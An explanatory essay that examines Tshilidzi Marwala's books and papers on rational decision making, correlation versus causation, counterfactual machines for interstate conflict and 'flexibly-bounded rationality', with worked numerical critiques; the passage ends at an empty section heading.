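# Tshilidzi Marwala on rationality, causality and AI in decision making

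## Marwala's two books and his definition of rationality

Tshilidzi Marwala (born 1971) is a South African engineer and artificial intelligence researcher who writes about what a person or machine needs to decide rationally. He argues that people fall short of rationality because they lack information and computing power, and that AI extends those limits but never removes them. He develops the argument in two books, *Causality, Correlation and Artificial Intelligence for Rational Decision Making* (2015) and *Rational Machines and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and in a series of short papers from 2013 to 2019.

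Marwala trained as a mechanical engineer. His Cambridge doctorate used neural networks, which are models loosely patterned on the brain that a computer tunes on examples, to find faults in structures from their vibrations. According to his official United Nations University profile, *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala*, he taught at the University of the Witwatersrand from 2003 to 2008, then moved to the University of Johannesburg as dean of engineering and ran that university from 2018 to February 2023. Much of his technical work concerned estimating missing values in a data set from the values present. He brought this approach to his theory of choice. Other writers note that people decide on incomplete information, and he proposes using computers to fill in the gaps. He pursued that theory in a project at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study, *Flexibly-bounded Rationality and Marginalisation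 of Irrationality Theories for Decision Making* (2013). He has been Rector of the United Nations University in Tokyo since 1 March 2023. Whitehead's *'Accuracy Is Not Truth'* (2026), a July 2026 report on a law conference where Marwala warned against relying on probabilistic AI, still gave him that title.

### The books and the papers around them

The 2015 book is mainly about methods. After the introduction, Marwala uses three of its ten chapters to build what he calls correlation machines (models that fill in missing values) and causal machines (models that map causes to effects). Three more chapters cover Granger causality (a statistical test of whether one series of numbers helps to predict another) and how it relates to other accounts of causation. Chapters eight and nine are about rationality itself. The applications come from biomedical engineering, machinery monitoring and conflict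 between states.

The 2021 book reverses those proportions. Its sixteen chapters begin with what rationality is and what a rational machine would be. They then cover expectation, choice, counterfactuals and opportunity cost, and ask whether machines can be rational, whether rationality can be measured and whether machine rationality is subjective. Later chapters compare groups with individuals and people with machines, and discuss markets and ethics. Elsevier, the publisher, presents the book as a response to laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which require machine decisions to be explainable. Marwala holds that the explanation must also be rational, or people can challenge the decision.

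Much of this had appeared before. Two papers from May and June 2013 contain the central thesis. A Springer monograph, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Rational Decision Making* (2014), added a theory of counterfactuals and four methods for dealing with irrelevant information. The 2021 chapters on whether machines can be rational, on measurement and on subjectivity take their titles from papers from 2018 and 2019, the last of which was *Relative rationality*. Elsevier says the 2021 book introduces flexibly bounded machine rationality "for the first time", but Marwala had already argued for it in 2018.

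The books have had a modest reception. The University of Johannesburg's research portal lists 65 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, for the 2015 book and 8 for the 2021 book. These counts include citations for the neural-network methods as well as for the theory of rationality, so they are a weak measure of the theory's influence. *Rationality in current era* (2022), a survey of the field, lists one of the 2018 papers in its bibliography. Published reviews of the two main books are hard to find, though Springer quotes a review of the 2014 monograph by G. R. Mayforth in *Computing Reviews* (December 2015), which called it "an important book".

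### Utility, optimization and the fitted function

Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. In *Semi-bounded Rationality*, the earliest paper of the series, Marwala (2013) defined it as the usefulness of an agent's decisions. In his later examples, a tomato seller maximizes utility by maximizing profit, and a stockbroker does so by maximizing what the market pays.

Economists use the word more abstractly. In the standard theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, preferences come first. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles, never prefers A to B and B to C without also preferring A to C, and meets two further technical conditions. Then there are numbers u(x), one for each outcome x, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

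V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. If her utility is money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has V = 5, while a two-thirds chance of losing €10 and a one-third chance of winning €20 has V = 0, so she takes the even chance. Utilities represent her preferences and don't have to equal profit. Marwala's habit of equating utility with one measurable quantity causes problems later.

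Optimization is the search for the option with the highest utility. The AI Marwala has in mind for this search is mostly a trained model, which he writes in *The limit of artificial intelligence* (Marwala, 2018) as y = f(x), where x is the input, y is the output, and f is the model that turns x into y. The model starts as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure runs past examples through it and changes the parameters until f(x) is close to the recorded y. Training is therefore also an optimization, one that improves the model's fit to the data.

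Making a decision with a model takes a further step after fitting it. *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence* (Marwala, 2017) gives the example of inflation targeting. An analyst fits a model that predicts inflation from economic variables, including the interest rate, then searches for the interest rate at which predicted inflation matches policymakers' target. The model may fit badly or the target may be a poor choice, and better algorithms help only with the fit.

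### Three conditions for a rational decision

The fullest early definition comes from Marwala (2013), in *Flexibly-bounded Rationality and Marginalization of Irrationality Theories for Decision Making*, dated June of that year. A decision is rational if it satisfies three conditions:

- Logic: the reasoning follows scientific principles.
- Information: the decision rests on evidence.
- Optimization: the decision maximizes utility.

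In the May paper, Marwala defined rational decision making by "logic and reason" and noted that some researchers also wanted the decision to be optimized. A month later he had made optimization part of his own definition. By 2017 he had added that the information must be relevant and the decision timely.

His examples show each condition failing. A man named Thendo uses irrelevant information when he asks his sister what colour her shoes are to decide how much coffee to drink. If he walks a kilometre before every sip, he wastes energy, so the decision is not optimized. If he pours the coffee from one glass to another before each sip for no reason, he is also being illogical. In another example, a woman travelling from Johannesburg to Vancouver is irrational because she wastes resources by going to London and then back to Nairobi on the way.

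According to the preface to the 2021 book, a rational decision maximizes net utility, which is the expected benefit of a choice minus the cost of obtaining it, and does so with the least energy. The coffee example had already suggested this definition, as had Marwala's remark in the 2017 paper that a rational traveller choosing between a car and a bicycle does not just pick the faster vehicle but weighs the time saved against the cost. The energy criterion may not add anything, because net utility already includes energy if energy is one of the costs. If saving energy is a separate goal, it can conflict with maximizing net utility, and a chooser then needs a rule for trading one against the other.

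Marwala concludes from the optimization condition that people are, on the whole, "fundamentally irrational beings". His examples support a weaker claim. The woman flying to Vancouver by way of Nairobi passes over a plainly better option that she could easily find, and most accounts of rationality would fault her for that. Someone who books a decent route after ten minutes of looking and misses a slightly better one has not made that mistake, but she also fails the optimization condition.

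### The flight from Johannesburg to New York

The 2017 paper gives a numerical example in which a traveller chooses a route from Johannesburg to New York. Marwala defines the utility of a route as 1 divided by its time in hours.

| Route | Hours | Utility (1/hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 18 | 0.0556 |
| Via London | 24 | 0.0417 |
| Via Paris | 26 | 0.0385 |
| Via Dubai | 36 | 0.0278 |

The direct flight has the highest utility, so the rational traveller takes it. With only these four routes and no uncertainty, any function that falls as time rises would rank them in the same order as the reciprocal does.

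Marwala's flight example leaves out the fare. Suppose, with invented prices, that the direct ticket costs $1,500 and the ticket via London $900. The London route takes six hours longer and saves $600, so a traveller who values her time at less than $100 an hour is better off stopping there. Marwala's own remark about the car and the bicycle implies that this comparison is needed. Subtracting the fare from the table's utility column would not fix the omission, because the fare is in dollars and the utility is in "per hour". To calculate net utility, somebody has to put both in a common unit by deciding what an hour is worth to this traveller. Comfort and the risk of a missed connection would have to be converted to the same unit too.

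Using the reciprocal of time as utility starts to matter once travel times are uncertain. Suppose one route gets her there in 18 hours with probability 0.6 and in 36 hours otherwise, while the route via London always takes 24 hours. The risky route has a higher expected utility, 0.6/18 + 0.4/36 = 0.0444 compared with 1/24 = 0.0417, even though it takes longer on average, at 25.2 hours. By choosing 1/time, Marwala assumes a preference for risk in travel time that many travellers would not share.

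He also uses this framework to revise the economic concept of opportunity cost, the benefit a chooser gives up by not taking another option. Marwala reasons that a rational chooser never gives up anything better than what she takes, so he proposes a "rational opportunity cost", a forgone option whose expected utility equals that of the chosen one. It exists only where two or more options tie for best. There is none in the flight example, though an economist would still say that the opportunity cost of flying direct is the next best option, the route via London. The revised concept omits this comparison with the next best option, which is the usual reason for asking about opportunity cost.

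### Simon's chooser and Marwala's

Marwala takes the limits in his theory from Herbert Simon, the American economist and AI pioneer who introduced the term "bounded rationality". Simon criticized the idea of economic man, an imaginary agent who knows all his options, foresees all their consequences and can do any calculation needed to choose the best. He wanted to replace it with a kind of rational behaviour that real organisms could carry out with the information and computing capacity they have. Chess was one of his examples. A player who tried to play perfectly by working through every line would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon wanted to know how people manage to play chess, some of them very well, without doing this.

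Part of his answer was satisficing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the chooser sets an aspiration level, a threshold for what is good enough, then goes through the options and stops at the first one that meets it.

In both 2013 papers, Marwala defines satisficing differently from Simon, as making an optimized decision when the data are incomplete and the model, often a human brain, is inconsistent. Such a chooser is still looking for the best option. In the flight example, suppose a satisficer in Simon's sense will accept any route under 30 hours and checks them in the order Dubai, Paris, London, direct. She rejects Dubai at 36 hours, accepts Paris at 26 and never looks at the rest. An optimizer who has time to check only three routes looks at Dubai, Paris and London, and books London at 24. With a faster computer, the optimizer finds the direct flight, while the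 satisficer books Paris sooner. The satisficer gets a better route only if she also raises her aspiration level. Marwala's thesis that technology moves the limits on choice therefore fits his own version of satisficing better than Simon's.

Marwala, like many economists since George Stigler's work of 1961, treats bounded rationality as optimization under constraints. Simon himself lent some support to this reading when he wrote of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". Marwala and Hurwitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories*, come closer to Simon's meaning when they call the result a "satisfactory and sufficient solution". But the constrained-optimization reading leaves out how a decision maker searches and when she stops, which Simon thought most needed explaining.

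### Prospect theory as risk aversion

In the 2018 paper, Marwala observes that Simon never said where the bounds on rationality lie. He credits the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with trying to locate them, and summarizes their 1979 prospect theory as "humans are risk averse agents". His earlier summaries were more accurate. In 2013 he noted that, under the theory, people judge outcomes from a reference position, and in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Theory* (2015) he described people as weighing potential losses against potential gains.

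The 2018 version leaves out half of the theory. Kahneman and Tversky held that people value changes from a reference point, that losses weigh more than equal gains, and that people become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from that point in either direction. They also held that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Ignoring the probability weights, a simple value function with these features is √x for a gain of x and −2√x for a loss of x. The factor of 2 is close to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 and to the mean of 1.97 found in a recent meta-analysis.

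Someone with this value function who is offered a sure $50 or an even chance of $100 takes the sure $50, because it is worth √50 ≈ 7.1 to her and the gamble is worth ½ × √100 = 5. If she must choose between a sure loss of $50 and an even chance of losing $100, she gambles, because the sure loss is worth about −14.1 and the gamble −10. She is therefore risk averse over gains and risk seeking over losses. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) recounts an experiment with this pattern, in which subjects chose between the same two options under different descriptions. 72% chose the safer option when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 78% chose the riskier one when they were described in terms of deaths.

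Risk aversion alone does not count against human rationality in the economist's sense. Someone who always buys insurance can be maximizing expected utility, with a utility function that flattens as wealth grows. Expected utility theory cannot easily explain why people switch from caution to gambling when only the description of a choice changes. Marwala asks in 2018 whether machines must be as risk averse as people, and answers that they are "what we make them to be". That is fair, but an engineer who tried to remove the human failing by making a machine less cautious would leave the gambling over losses unchanged.

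## Correlation, causation and rational counterfactuals

Marwala's rational decision maker needs reasonably complete information and a way to predict the consequences of each option. In his May 2013 paper, the correlation machine provides the information and the causal machine predicts the consequences.

### The two machines

The correlation machine is an auto-associative network, which is a neural network that an engineer trains to give back its own inputs. Such a network usually has a narrow middle layer, so it can't just copy each number across. It can reproduce its inputs only by using the way they vary together. *Causality, Correlation And Artificial Intelligence For Rational Decision Making* gives the procedure for filling a gap:

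1. Train the network on complete records until its outputs closely match its inputs.
2. Take a record with a missing value, insert a guess, and let an optimizer change the guess until the network reproduces the whole record as closely as possible.
3. Keep the search within plausible bounds for the missing value.

Suppose a simple network has learned from records in which b is always twice a, and a new record has a = 3 but is missing b. If the guess is b = 10, the network returns a = 4.6 and b = 9.2, the nearest pair that fits the rule, and the squared error is 1.6² + 0.8² = 3.2. If the guess is b = 6, the network returns both numbers unchanged and the error is 0, so 6 is the estimate for the missing value.

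For this purpose it doesn't matter why b is twice a. In a 2013 article for the South African magazine *The Thinker*, Marwala explains that two correlated variables share a "base structure". Dark clouds and rain go together because water vapour causes both. Statisticians would call the water vapour a common cause, or confounder.

The causal machine is a network that maps inputs to an output, written as y = f(x) in his later papers. In the same article, Marwala describes its neurons as transmitting information from the cause to the effect. But the engineer chooses which variable is the input. She could also train a network to predict clouds from rain, and information would then pass from the effect to the cause. Neither the network's structure nor its training is evidence of which variable causes the other. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, says that a major limitation of the methods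 it covers is that almost all of them rely on association. The possible exception is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions.

### Information flow and the saying about birth

In the 2015 book, Marwala holds that one variable causes another only if information flows from the first to the second. He takes this idea from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who analysed causation as a physical process that carries something from cause to effect. Marwala infers that an effect must be correlated with the earlier state of its cause. There are exceptions, such as a heating system with a good thermostat. It burns more fuel on cold days to keep the room at 20 degrees, so fuel use and room temperature are almost uncorrelated even though the fuel heats the room.

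Marwala tests the criterion on a Tshivenda saying, "Tsho bebiwaho tsho fa", which means that those who are born will die. He writes that some people take it to mean that birth causes death. He replies that information does flow from birth to death "but this is not causal information", and that the real cause may have been a road accident.

If Marwala is right about the saying, a flow of information is not sufficient for causation, and he needs a way to distinguish causal from non-causal information. The Thinker article says only that what a cause transmits depends on the case. Defining causal information as whatever causes transmit would be circular.

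Marwala also calls the correlation between birth and death in this example perfect, but everyone in a data set of people has been born, so birth doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined. Birth is also a necessary condition of dying in a road accident. People leave it out of the explanation because they want to know why this person died on this day when others who had been born too did not. Measuring information flow wouldn't show which comparison they have in mind.

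The book's opening chapter also describes a more usable account by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. B is a prima facie cause of a later event A if B raises the probability of A, so that P(A|B) > P(A). The cause is spurious if some earlier factor C explains the connection, so that P(A|B, C) = P(A|C). A falling barometer is a prima facie cause of a storm, but it doesn't change the probability of a storm for someone who already knows the air pressure. Suppes's test handles Marwala's base structures, provided someone has recorded C.

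### Granger, Rubin and Pearl

The book's main statistical tool is Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. As Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, explains, X Granger-causes Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. An analyst fits one model of Y to Y's past and a second to the past of both series, and compares their squared errors:

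F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/(p₂ − p₁)] / [RSS₂/(n − p₂)]

RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared errors of the smaller and larger models, p₁ and p₂ are their numbers of parameters, and n is the number of data points. If adding two past values of X cuts the sum of squared errors from 120 to 100, with n = 104 and p₂ = 4, then F = (20/2)/(100/100) = 10. Chance alone would produce an F above about 3.1 only one time in twenty.

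A large F shows that X helps to predict Y. *Machine Learning* gives the example of a car's turn indicator and steering wheel, whose positions are highly correlated although neither moves the other. Drivers usually indicate before they turn, so the indicator would also pass Granger's test as a cause of steering. Marwala replaces the usual linear models with neural networks, which can also detect curved relationships, but the test still measures only prediction.

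The statistician Donald Rubin and the computer scientist Judea Pearl define causes by what would happen under an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. In Rubin's framework, which builds on earlier work by Jerzy Neyman, each person has one outcome with a treatment and another without it. The causal effect is the difference between the two outcomes, although nobody can observe both. Pearl draws a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and distinguishes the probability of Y when X happens to be 4 from the probability of Y when somebody sets X to 4.

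According to the publisher's description, Marwala's 2015 book unifies the Rubin, Pearl and Granger models. His argument is in chapter six, but the freely available pages give his conclusion without the reasoning. Rubin's and Pearl's models are easier to connect with each other than with Granger's, because both compare outcomes under different treatments. Pearl and Rubin still disagree about method. Pearl (2022) wrote of "fundamental disagreements" with Rubin and two other researchers, and on his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, he objected to the "graph-avoiding frameworks" of Rubin and three economists. According to *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), Pearl sees Granger causality as correlation with a time order added. A unified theory would have to specify the extra assumptions needed to turn a prediction into a claim about intervention.

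### Why a good predictor can give bad advice

Suppose a hidden variable Z drives both X and Y:

X = Z + noise₁
Y = Z + noise₂

Z and the two noises are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y then each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1, so the slope of the regression of Y on X is 1/2. When X happens to be 4, the best prediction of Y is 2.

An analyst who wants Y = 2 searches the fitted model for the X that predicts it, as Marwala does with interest rates and inflation. The search returns X = 4. But if the analyst sets X to 4, Z and the second noise don't change, and the mean of Y remains 0. The prediction is right for cases in which X reaches 4 without intervention, because a high X then indicates a high Z. More data would only make the estimate of the slope, 1/2, more precise.

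No one could detect the mistake from the data either. Suppose instead that X causes Y, with Y = X/2 + noise and a noise variance of 1.5. X and Y have the same variances and covariance as before, and since everything is normally distributed, the data have the same distribution in both cases. In this second case, though, setting X to 4 does raise the mean of Y to 2. Telling the two cases apart requires an experiment or knowledge from outside the data.

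Marwala's inflation example is open to the same error. Central banks tend to raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates can precede high inflation in the records. A model that fits those records well could recommend a rate cut to bring inflation down.

*Causality* (2017), a chapter by Marwala on causality in economics and finance, uses the link between circumcision and HIV risk as an example in which researchers intervened. Circumcised men had lower infection rates in many surveys, but circumcision also varies with religion and sexual behaviour. In trials in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda, researchers then assigned men to circumcision at random and found that it cut their risk by half or more.

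### The rational counterfactual

A counterfactual describes what would have happened if the facts had been different. Marwala (2014), in *Rational Counterfactuals*, gives the example that George Bush would not have gone to war with Iraq if Saddam Hussein had left Kuwait alone. Any fact has many counterfactuals, and Marwala calls one rational if its change to the facts best achieves a desired outcome. He builds a machine to find that counterfactual.

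The machine consists of a fitted model and an optimizer, and Marwala applied it to disputes between pairs of states. He trained a neuro-fuzzy model, which combines a neural network with if-then rules that can hold to a degree, on 500 conflict cases and 500 peaceful ones. The test set had 392 of each, 784 in all. Simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some backward steps early on so as not to get stuck, then looked for inputs that minimized the squared gap between the model's output and the target, peace. He reports one result, with every variable scaled from 0 to 1:

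| Variable | Factual (war) | Counterfactual (peace) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between capitals | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shared border | 1 | 1 |
| Major-power status | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alliance | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Democracy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic interdependence | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Military capability | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Two of the counterfactual values in the paper have the label "D". In the table, the first, 0.7, is assumed to be distance because it appears where distance should. If so, the two capitals move from the shortest distance in the data to seven tenths of the way up the scale while the states still share a border, which no foreign ministry could act on. Some of the other values describe no actual pair of states, because Marwala codes two countries as either allies (1) or not (0), and major-power status as 0, 0.5 or 1.

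These faults arise because the optimizer's objective has no term for the cost or feasibility of a change, although he begins the paper by defining rational choice as maximizing *net* utility. The method would be closer to his definition if it searched only possible values of changeable variables and subtracted the cost of each change.

The causal problem would remain. Marwala writes a counterfactual as a structural equation, y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and reads it as what y would be if the inputs took certain values. That reading holds if f describes how y responds when somebody changes the inputs. He estimated f from records of what had occurred together, so it may predict the effect of such a change no better than the slope of 1/2 does in the X, Y and Z example.

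### The 286 conflicts

Other versions of the conflict study do not involve moving capital cities. Marwala's 2017 paper on rational choice lets the optimizer change only four "controllable" variables: democracy, alliances, trade dependency and capability, which measures the balance of power between the two states. It reports that changing democracy alone could have avoided 90% of 286 conflicts, alliances 77%, trade dependency 98% and capability 99%, and that changing all four could have avoided every conflict.

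The 286 conflicts come from an earlier study by Marwala, Lagazio and Tettey (2007), *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes*, which reported 100% for both dependency and capability. The data covered pairs of states from 1946 to 1992, with one record per pair per year. The test set had 392 records in which a dispute began and 26,345 in which none did. A neural network correctly predicted 286 of the disputes and missed 106. It also predicted 6,851 disputes that never happened, so about one in 25 of its predicted disputes occurred.

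For each of the 286 cases, the optimizer then changed the inputs to try to switch the network's prediction from dispute to peace. The percentages are the shares of cases in which it succeeded. They describe how the network's predictions respond to new inputs, not observed cases of a policy change preventing a dispute.

They would be estimates of avoidable conflict only under several assumptions. One is that no unrecorded factor affects both the inputs and the risk of a dispute. Long-standing hostility between two governments is an obvious candidate for such a factor, because it can reduce their trade and also lead to threats of force. If hostility is Z, a trade deal that does not change it may do little for peace. Another assumption is that the expectation of a dispute does not affect trade or alliances, though firms may well pull out of a country when they expect trouble.

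The network's predictions would have to hold for the new inputs too, including combinations that are rare or absent in the records. An optimizer is good at finding such combinations because it keeps searching until the network gives the desired output. How a variable changes would also have to make no difference, so that a democracy imposed by invasion would carry the same risk as one that developed domestically.

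Capability shows how easily a model's output can turn into odd advice. Marwala and colleagues measured it as the ratio of the stronger state's power to the weaker's, and associated near-equal power with more disputes. By this measure, using capability to promote peace would mean making the two states less equal. But they suggested industrial and demographic development, which would narrow the gap if the weaker state were the one developing.

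They acknowledged that acting on every predicted dispute would waste resources on false alarms, and suggested ignoring low-confidence predictions. They also wanted experts to judge which changes were practical, and wrote that it "would not be advisable to apply this model blindly". The 2017 paper does not mention the false alarms and advises policymakers to focus on democratization and economic cooperation.

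### What a one-year lag can fix

Marwala's best defence is that he took some care over causation. Both studies use inputs from the year before, "to make temporally plausible any inference of causation", and the 2007 data include only the year a dispute began. A dispute that starts this year can't have reduced last year's trade. Restricting the search to controllable variables also means a government could try to follow the advice.

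But a lag doesn't remove a hidden common cause. Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky (2017), in *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect*, counted 54 political science articles from 2014 alone that either used a lag to deal with such problems or lagged a variable without giving a reason. They show that lagging solves the problem only if the unobserved causes have no dynamics, meaning that last year's values don't carry over into this year's. Nobody can test that directly, because the causes are unobserved. In their simulations, lagging was often worse than ignoring the problem.

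The X, Y and Z example shows why. If Z has a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next, regressing this year's Y on last year's X lowers the slope from 0.5 to 0.45, so using the model to reach Y = 2 now gives X ≈ 4.4. Setting last year's X to that value would still have left the mean of Y at 0. If Z were uncorrelated from year to year, the slope would be 0 and the lag would have exposed the false connection. Hostility between states often lasts for decades, so the conflict studies are probably much closer to the 0.9 case.

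### Finding causes without experiments

In his later work, Marwala asks which variables cause which, a question that the conflict studies had assumed away. *A multivariate additive noise model for complete causal discovery* (2018), which he wrote with Pramod Kumar Parida and Snehashish Chakraverty, tries to recover a whole graph of causes from data with no time order.

Additive noise models use an asymmetry between cause and effect. Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y is X plus noise that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The noise has the same distribution whatever X is, but the spread of X depends on Y, because Y = 0 fixes X at 0 while Y = 1 leaves X as either 0 or 1. If the leftover variation is unrelated to the predictor only when Y is predicted from X, an analyst can infer that X is the cause. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) proved that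 this structure makes the full graph identifiable under mild conditions. The method fails when relationships are linear and all the noise is normal, as in the X, Y and Z example.

The 2018 model extends the approach to many variables and scores each possible direction with what the paper calls a causal influence factor. The paper reports that it outperformed three established methods, one of them from the 2013 work, with no missing or wrong directions and a "few extra" ones. Extra directions are also errors for a policymaker, who could act on a variable that has no effect. In the University of Johannesburg's *Artificial Intelligence breakthrough by UJ and NIT researchers*, Marwala called the model especially useful where "no controlled or natural experiments are possible". Standard additive noise models assume that the data leave out no common cause, which is hardest to check in those same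 cases.

In the same announcement he dismissed the belief that an owl hooting on a roof brings bad luck, saying the owl is "merely correlated in time" with what follows. The main objection to reading Granger causality as causation is also that it may reflect only correlation in time.

Adedayo tries to fix Granger causality by requiring two tests. The first checks whether X's past is associated with Y, and the second checks whether that association remains after accounting for the other variables. A link produced by a recorded common cause can pass the first test but should fail the second. The second test can go wrong when it accounts for a common *effect*. For example, burglaries and earthquakes both set off alarms, so they appear related among houses whose alarm has rung, even if they aren't. The first test catches this error. On Adedayo's own simulated data, the two-test version found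 94% of the true links, and 99% of the links it reported were real. On simulated data from the makers of a rival method, 61% of the links it reported were real.

The repair assumes that the data contain every relevant variable. If Z persists from year to year but is not recorded, last year's X is correlated with this year's Y. Because X is a noisy measure of Z, it also helps to predict Y after the analyst accounts for Y's own past, so the false link passes both tests.

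Researchers now ask whether large language models, which learn by predicting text, can reason about causes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) points to tests by Dettki and colleagues of whether the models reason about causes the way people do. Matching people would be a mixed result given Marwala's view that human intuition evolved to identify causes through correlation. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* argues on theoretical grounds that language models achieve Granger-style prediction but not Pearl's intervention. That argument is about what prediction alone can establish. But the models' training text includes reports of experiments, and a model that can run programs or control laboratory equipment can set a variable itself and record what happens.

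## Flexibly-bounded rationality: how AI is said to widen the limits on choice

Marwala designed the correlation and causal machines to support his claim that technology can move the limits in Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality. He called the idea "semi-bounded rationality" in May 2013 and "flexibly-bounded rationality" a month later.

Semi-bounded and flexibly-bounded rationality are the same theory. In June, Marwala cited his May paper as the one that proposed flexibly-bounded rationality, although that phrase does not appear in it. "Flexibly-bounded" is the better name, because "semi-bounded" suggests that some limits have gone, and he claims only that they shift. In both papers he insists that Simon's theory does not "truncate" the theory of rationality. The standard for a rational decision stays the same, and the bounds mark how far a chooser can apply it. The May paper also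 included a "control device", which calculates the utility of each option and picks the highest without learning from the result, but Marwala left it out in June.

### Four premises

The argument has four premises. The first three are in the 2013 papers, and Marwala added the fourth in his 2015 paper on economic theory:

1. Signal processing removes some of the error from measurements.
2. Missing-data methods fill in some of the information a chooser lacks.
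3. AI can replace the human brain, which decides differently when its owner is hungry or angry.
4. Computers keep getting faster, so machines can decide sooner.

He concludes that Simon's bounds are "in effect flexible".

Signal processing works best on random error. Suppose a thermometer's readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Averaging 100 readings cuts the typical error to 0.1 degrees. But if the thermometer also reads 2 degrees too high, the average will be 2 degrees too high as well, and extra readings will only make the user more confident in the wrong value. In the May paper Marwala also proposes filtering out outliers, which is risky when an outlier is the first sign of a failing machine. He is right to claim only a partial correction.

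The missing-data premise is weaker, because an estimated value adds no new observation. In the earlier example, the correlation machine fills in b = 6 for a record with a = 3, because b was twice a in the training records. Anyone who knows that rule and a can already work out b. The method is still useful, since it applies the pattern in other records to this one and lets a model that needs complete inputs run. But it can mislead a user who forgets that 6 is an estimate. Suppose b is really 2a plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the decision goes wrong if b is above 7. A user who treats 6 as a measurement would miss the 16% chance that the decision goes wrong.

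There is a stronger case that real observations improve decisions. Good's principle, named after the statistician I. J. Good, holds that a person can't expect to do worse by looking at relevant, free information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is true of one person deciding with definite probabilities, but it can fail when other people respond to what she knows. For example, sellers of used cars may get lower offers because buyers suspect them of knowing about faults. Within its limits, the principle supports buying a better sensor more than estimating what the sensor would have shown.

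The evidence for replacing an inconsistent brain is stronger and predates Marwala's theory. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did better. Robyn Dawes later found that even formulas with crude weights, such as equal weights for every factor, beat clinical intuition. He also pointed out that a person still had to choose the factors.

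A consistent machine can still be less accurate than an inconsistent person. When someone estimates a fixed quantity, the expected squared error is the square of the bias (the average error) plus the variance (the scatter of the estimates). A person whose estimates are 1 unit too high on average, with a variance of 4, has an expected squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. A machine that is always 3 units too high has no variance, but its expected squared error is 9.

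### Faster and cheaper search

Marwala based the computing premise on Moore's Law, which he takes to mean that the processing power of machines is always increasing. The price of AI has since fallen much faster than the price of computing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. They estimate that the price of computing power fell only a sixth as fast, so better hardware probably explains a small part of the change.

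*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given level of performance fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. The decline for any one level slows over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate, made with a different method, of about 3-fold a year for one mathematics test and 24.5-fold for another. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

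All these estimates support the premise that machines can search more for the same money. But they concern questions that someone has already set and can grade, and a faster search does not improve a decision if the goal is wrong. In the flight example, a faster computer finds the direct route sooner, but a traveller who would rather have saved $600 still overpays.

A wider search can also just turn up bigger mistakes. Suppose every option is really worth 0, and a model's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of 10 options will appear to be worth about 1.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, though both are still worth 0.

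### Masindi's two consultations

In both 2013 papers, Marwala combines the claim that the bounds move with the principle that rationality is indivisible. In the June paper, he illustrates this principle with a young man named Masindi, who learns that he has a heart problem and consults an astrologer. The astrologer throws some bones and tells him to climb Mountain Luvhola. Marwala considers Masindi irrational if he accepts this advice and rational if he goes to a cardiologist instead. If Masindi sees both, Marwala classes him as irrational, not half rational, because even "a small dose of irrationality" makes the whole process irrational.

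For the same reason, Marwala rejects Edward Tsang's 2008 argument that computational intelligence determines "effective rationality". Marwala takes this to imply that rationality comes in degrees, and replies that it is "either there or absent". He argues in the May paper that rationality can't be broken into pieces and then reassembled into the whole.

That may be true of perfect rationality, but it doesn't rule out degrees. A shape is either a perfect circle or not, but some drawings come closer than others. Marwala also needs degrees of rationality, since moving the bounds is only worth doing if it brings a chooser closer to perfect rationality. Muller and Marwala (2019), in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, repeat that one irrational action makes the entire process irrational. But they also write that better analysis can bring about its "(partial) rationalization",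 and they describe bounded rationality as quantifying the extent of irrationality. In 2013 Marwala had denied that rationality could be quantified. The same difficulty affects his later claim that machines can be "more rational" than people.

The principle also gives Masindi's family little guidance. If the astrologer charges a small fee and calms him before an operation, the visit may have positive net utility, the test Marwala later adopted. If Masindi has a bad heart and follows advice to climb a mountain, he may die. Marwala calls the process irrational in both cases.

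### The marginalization of irrationality

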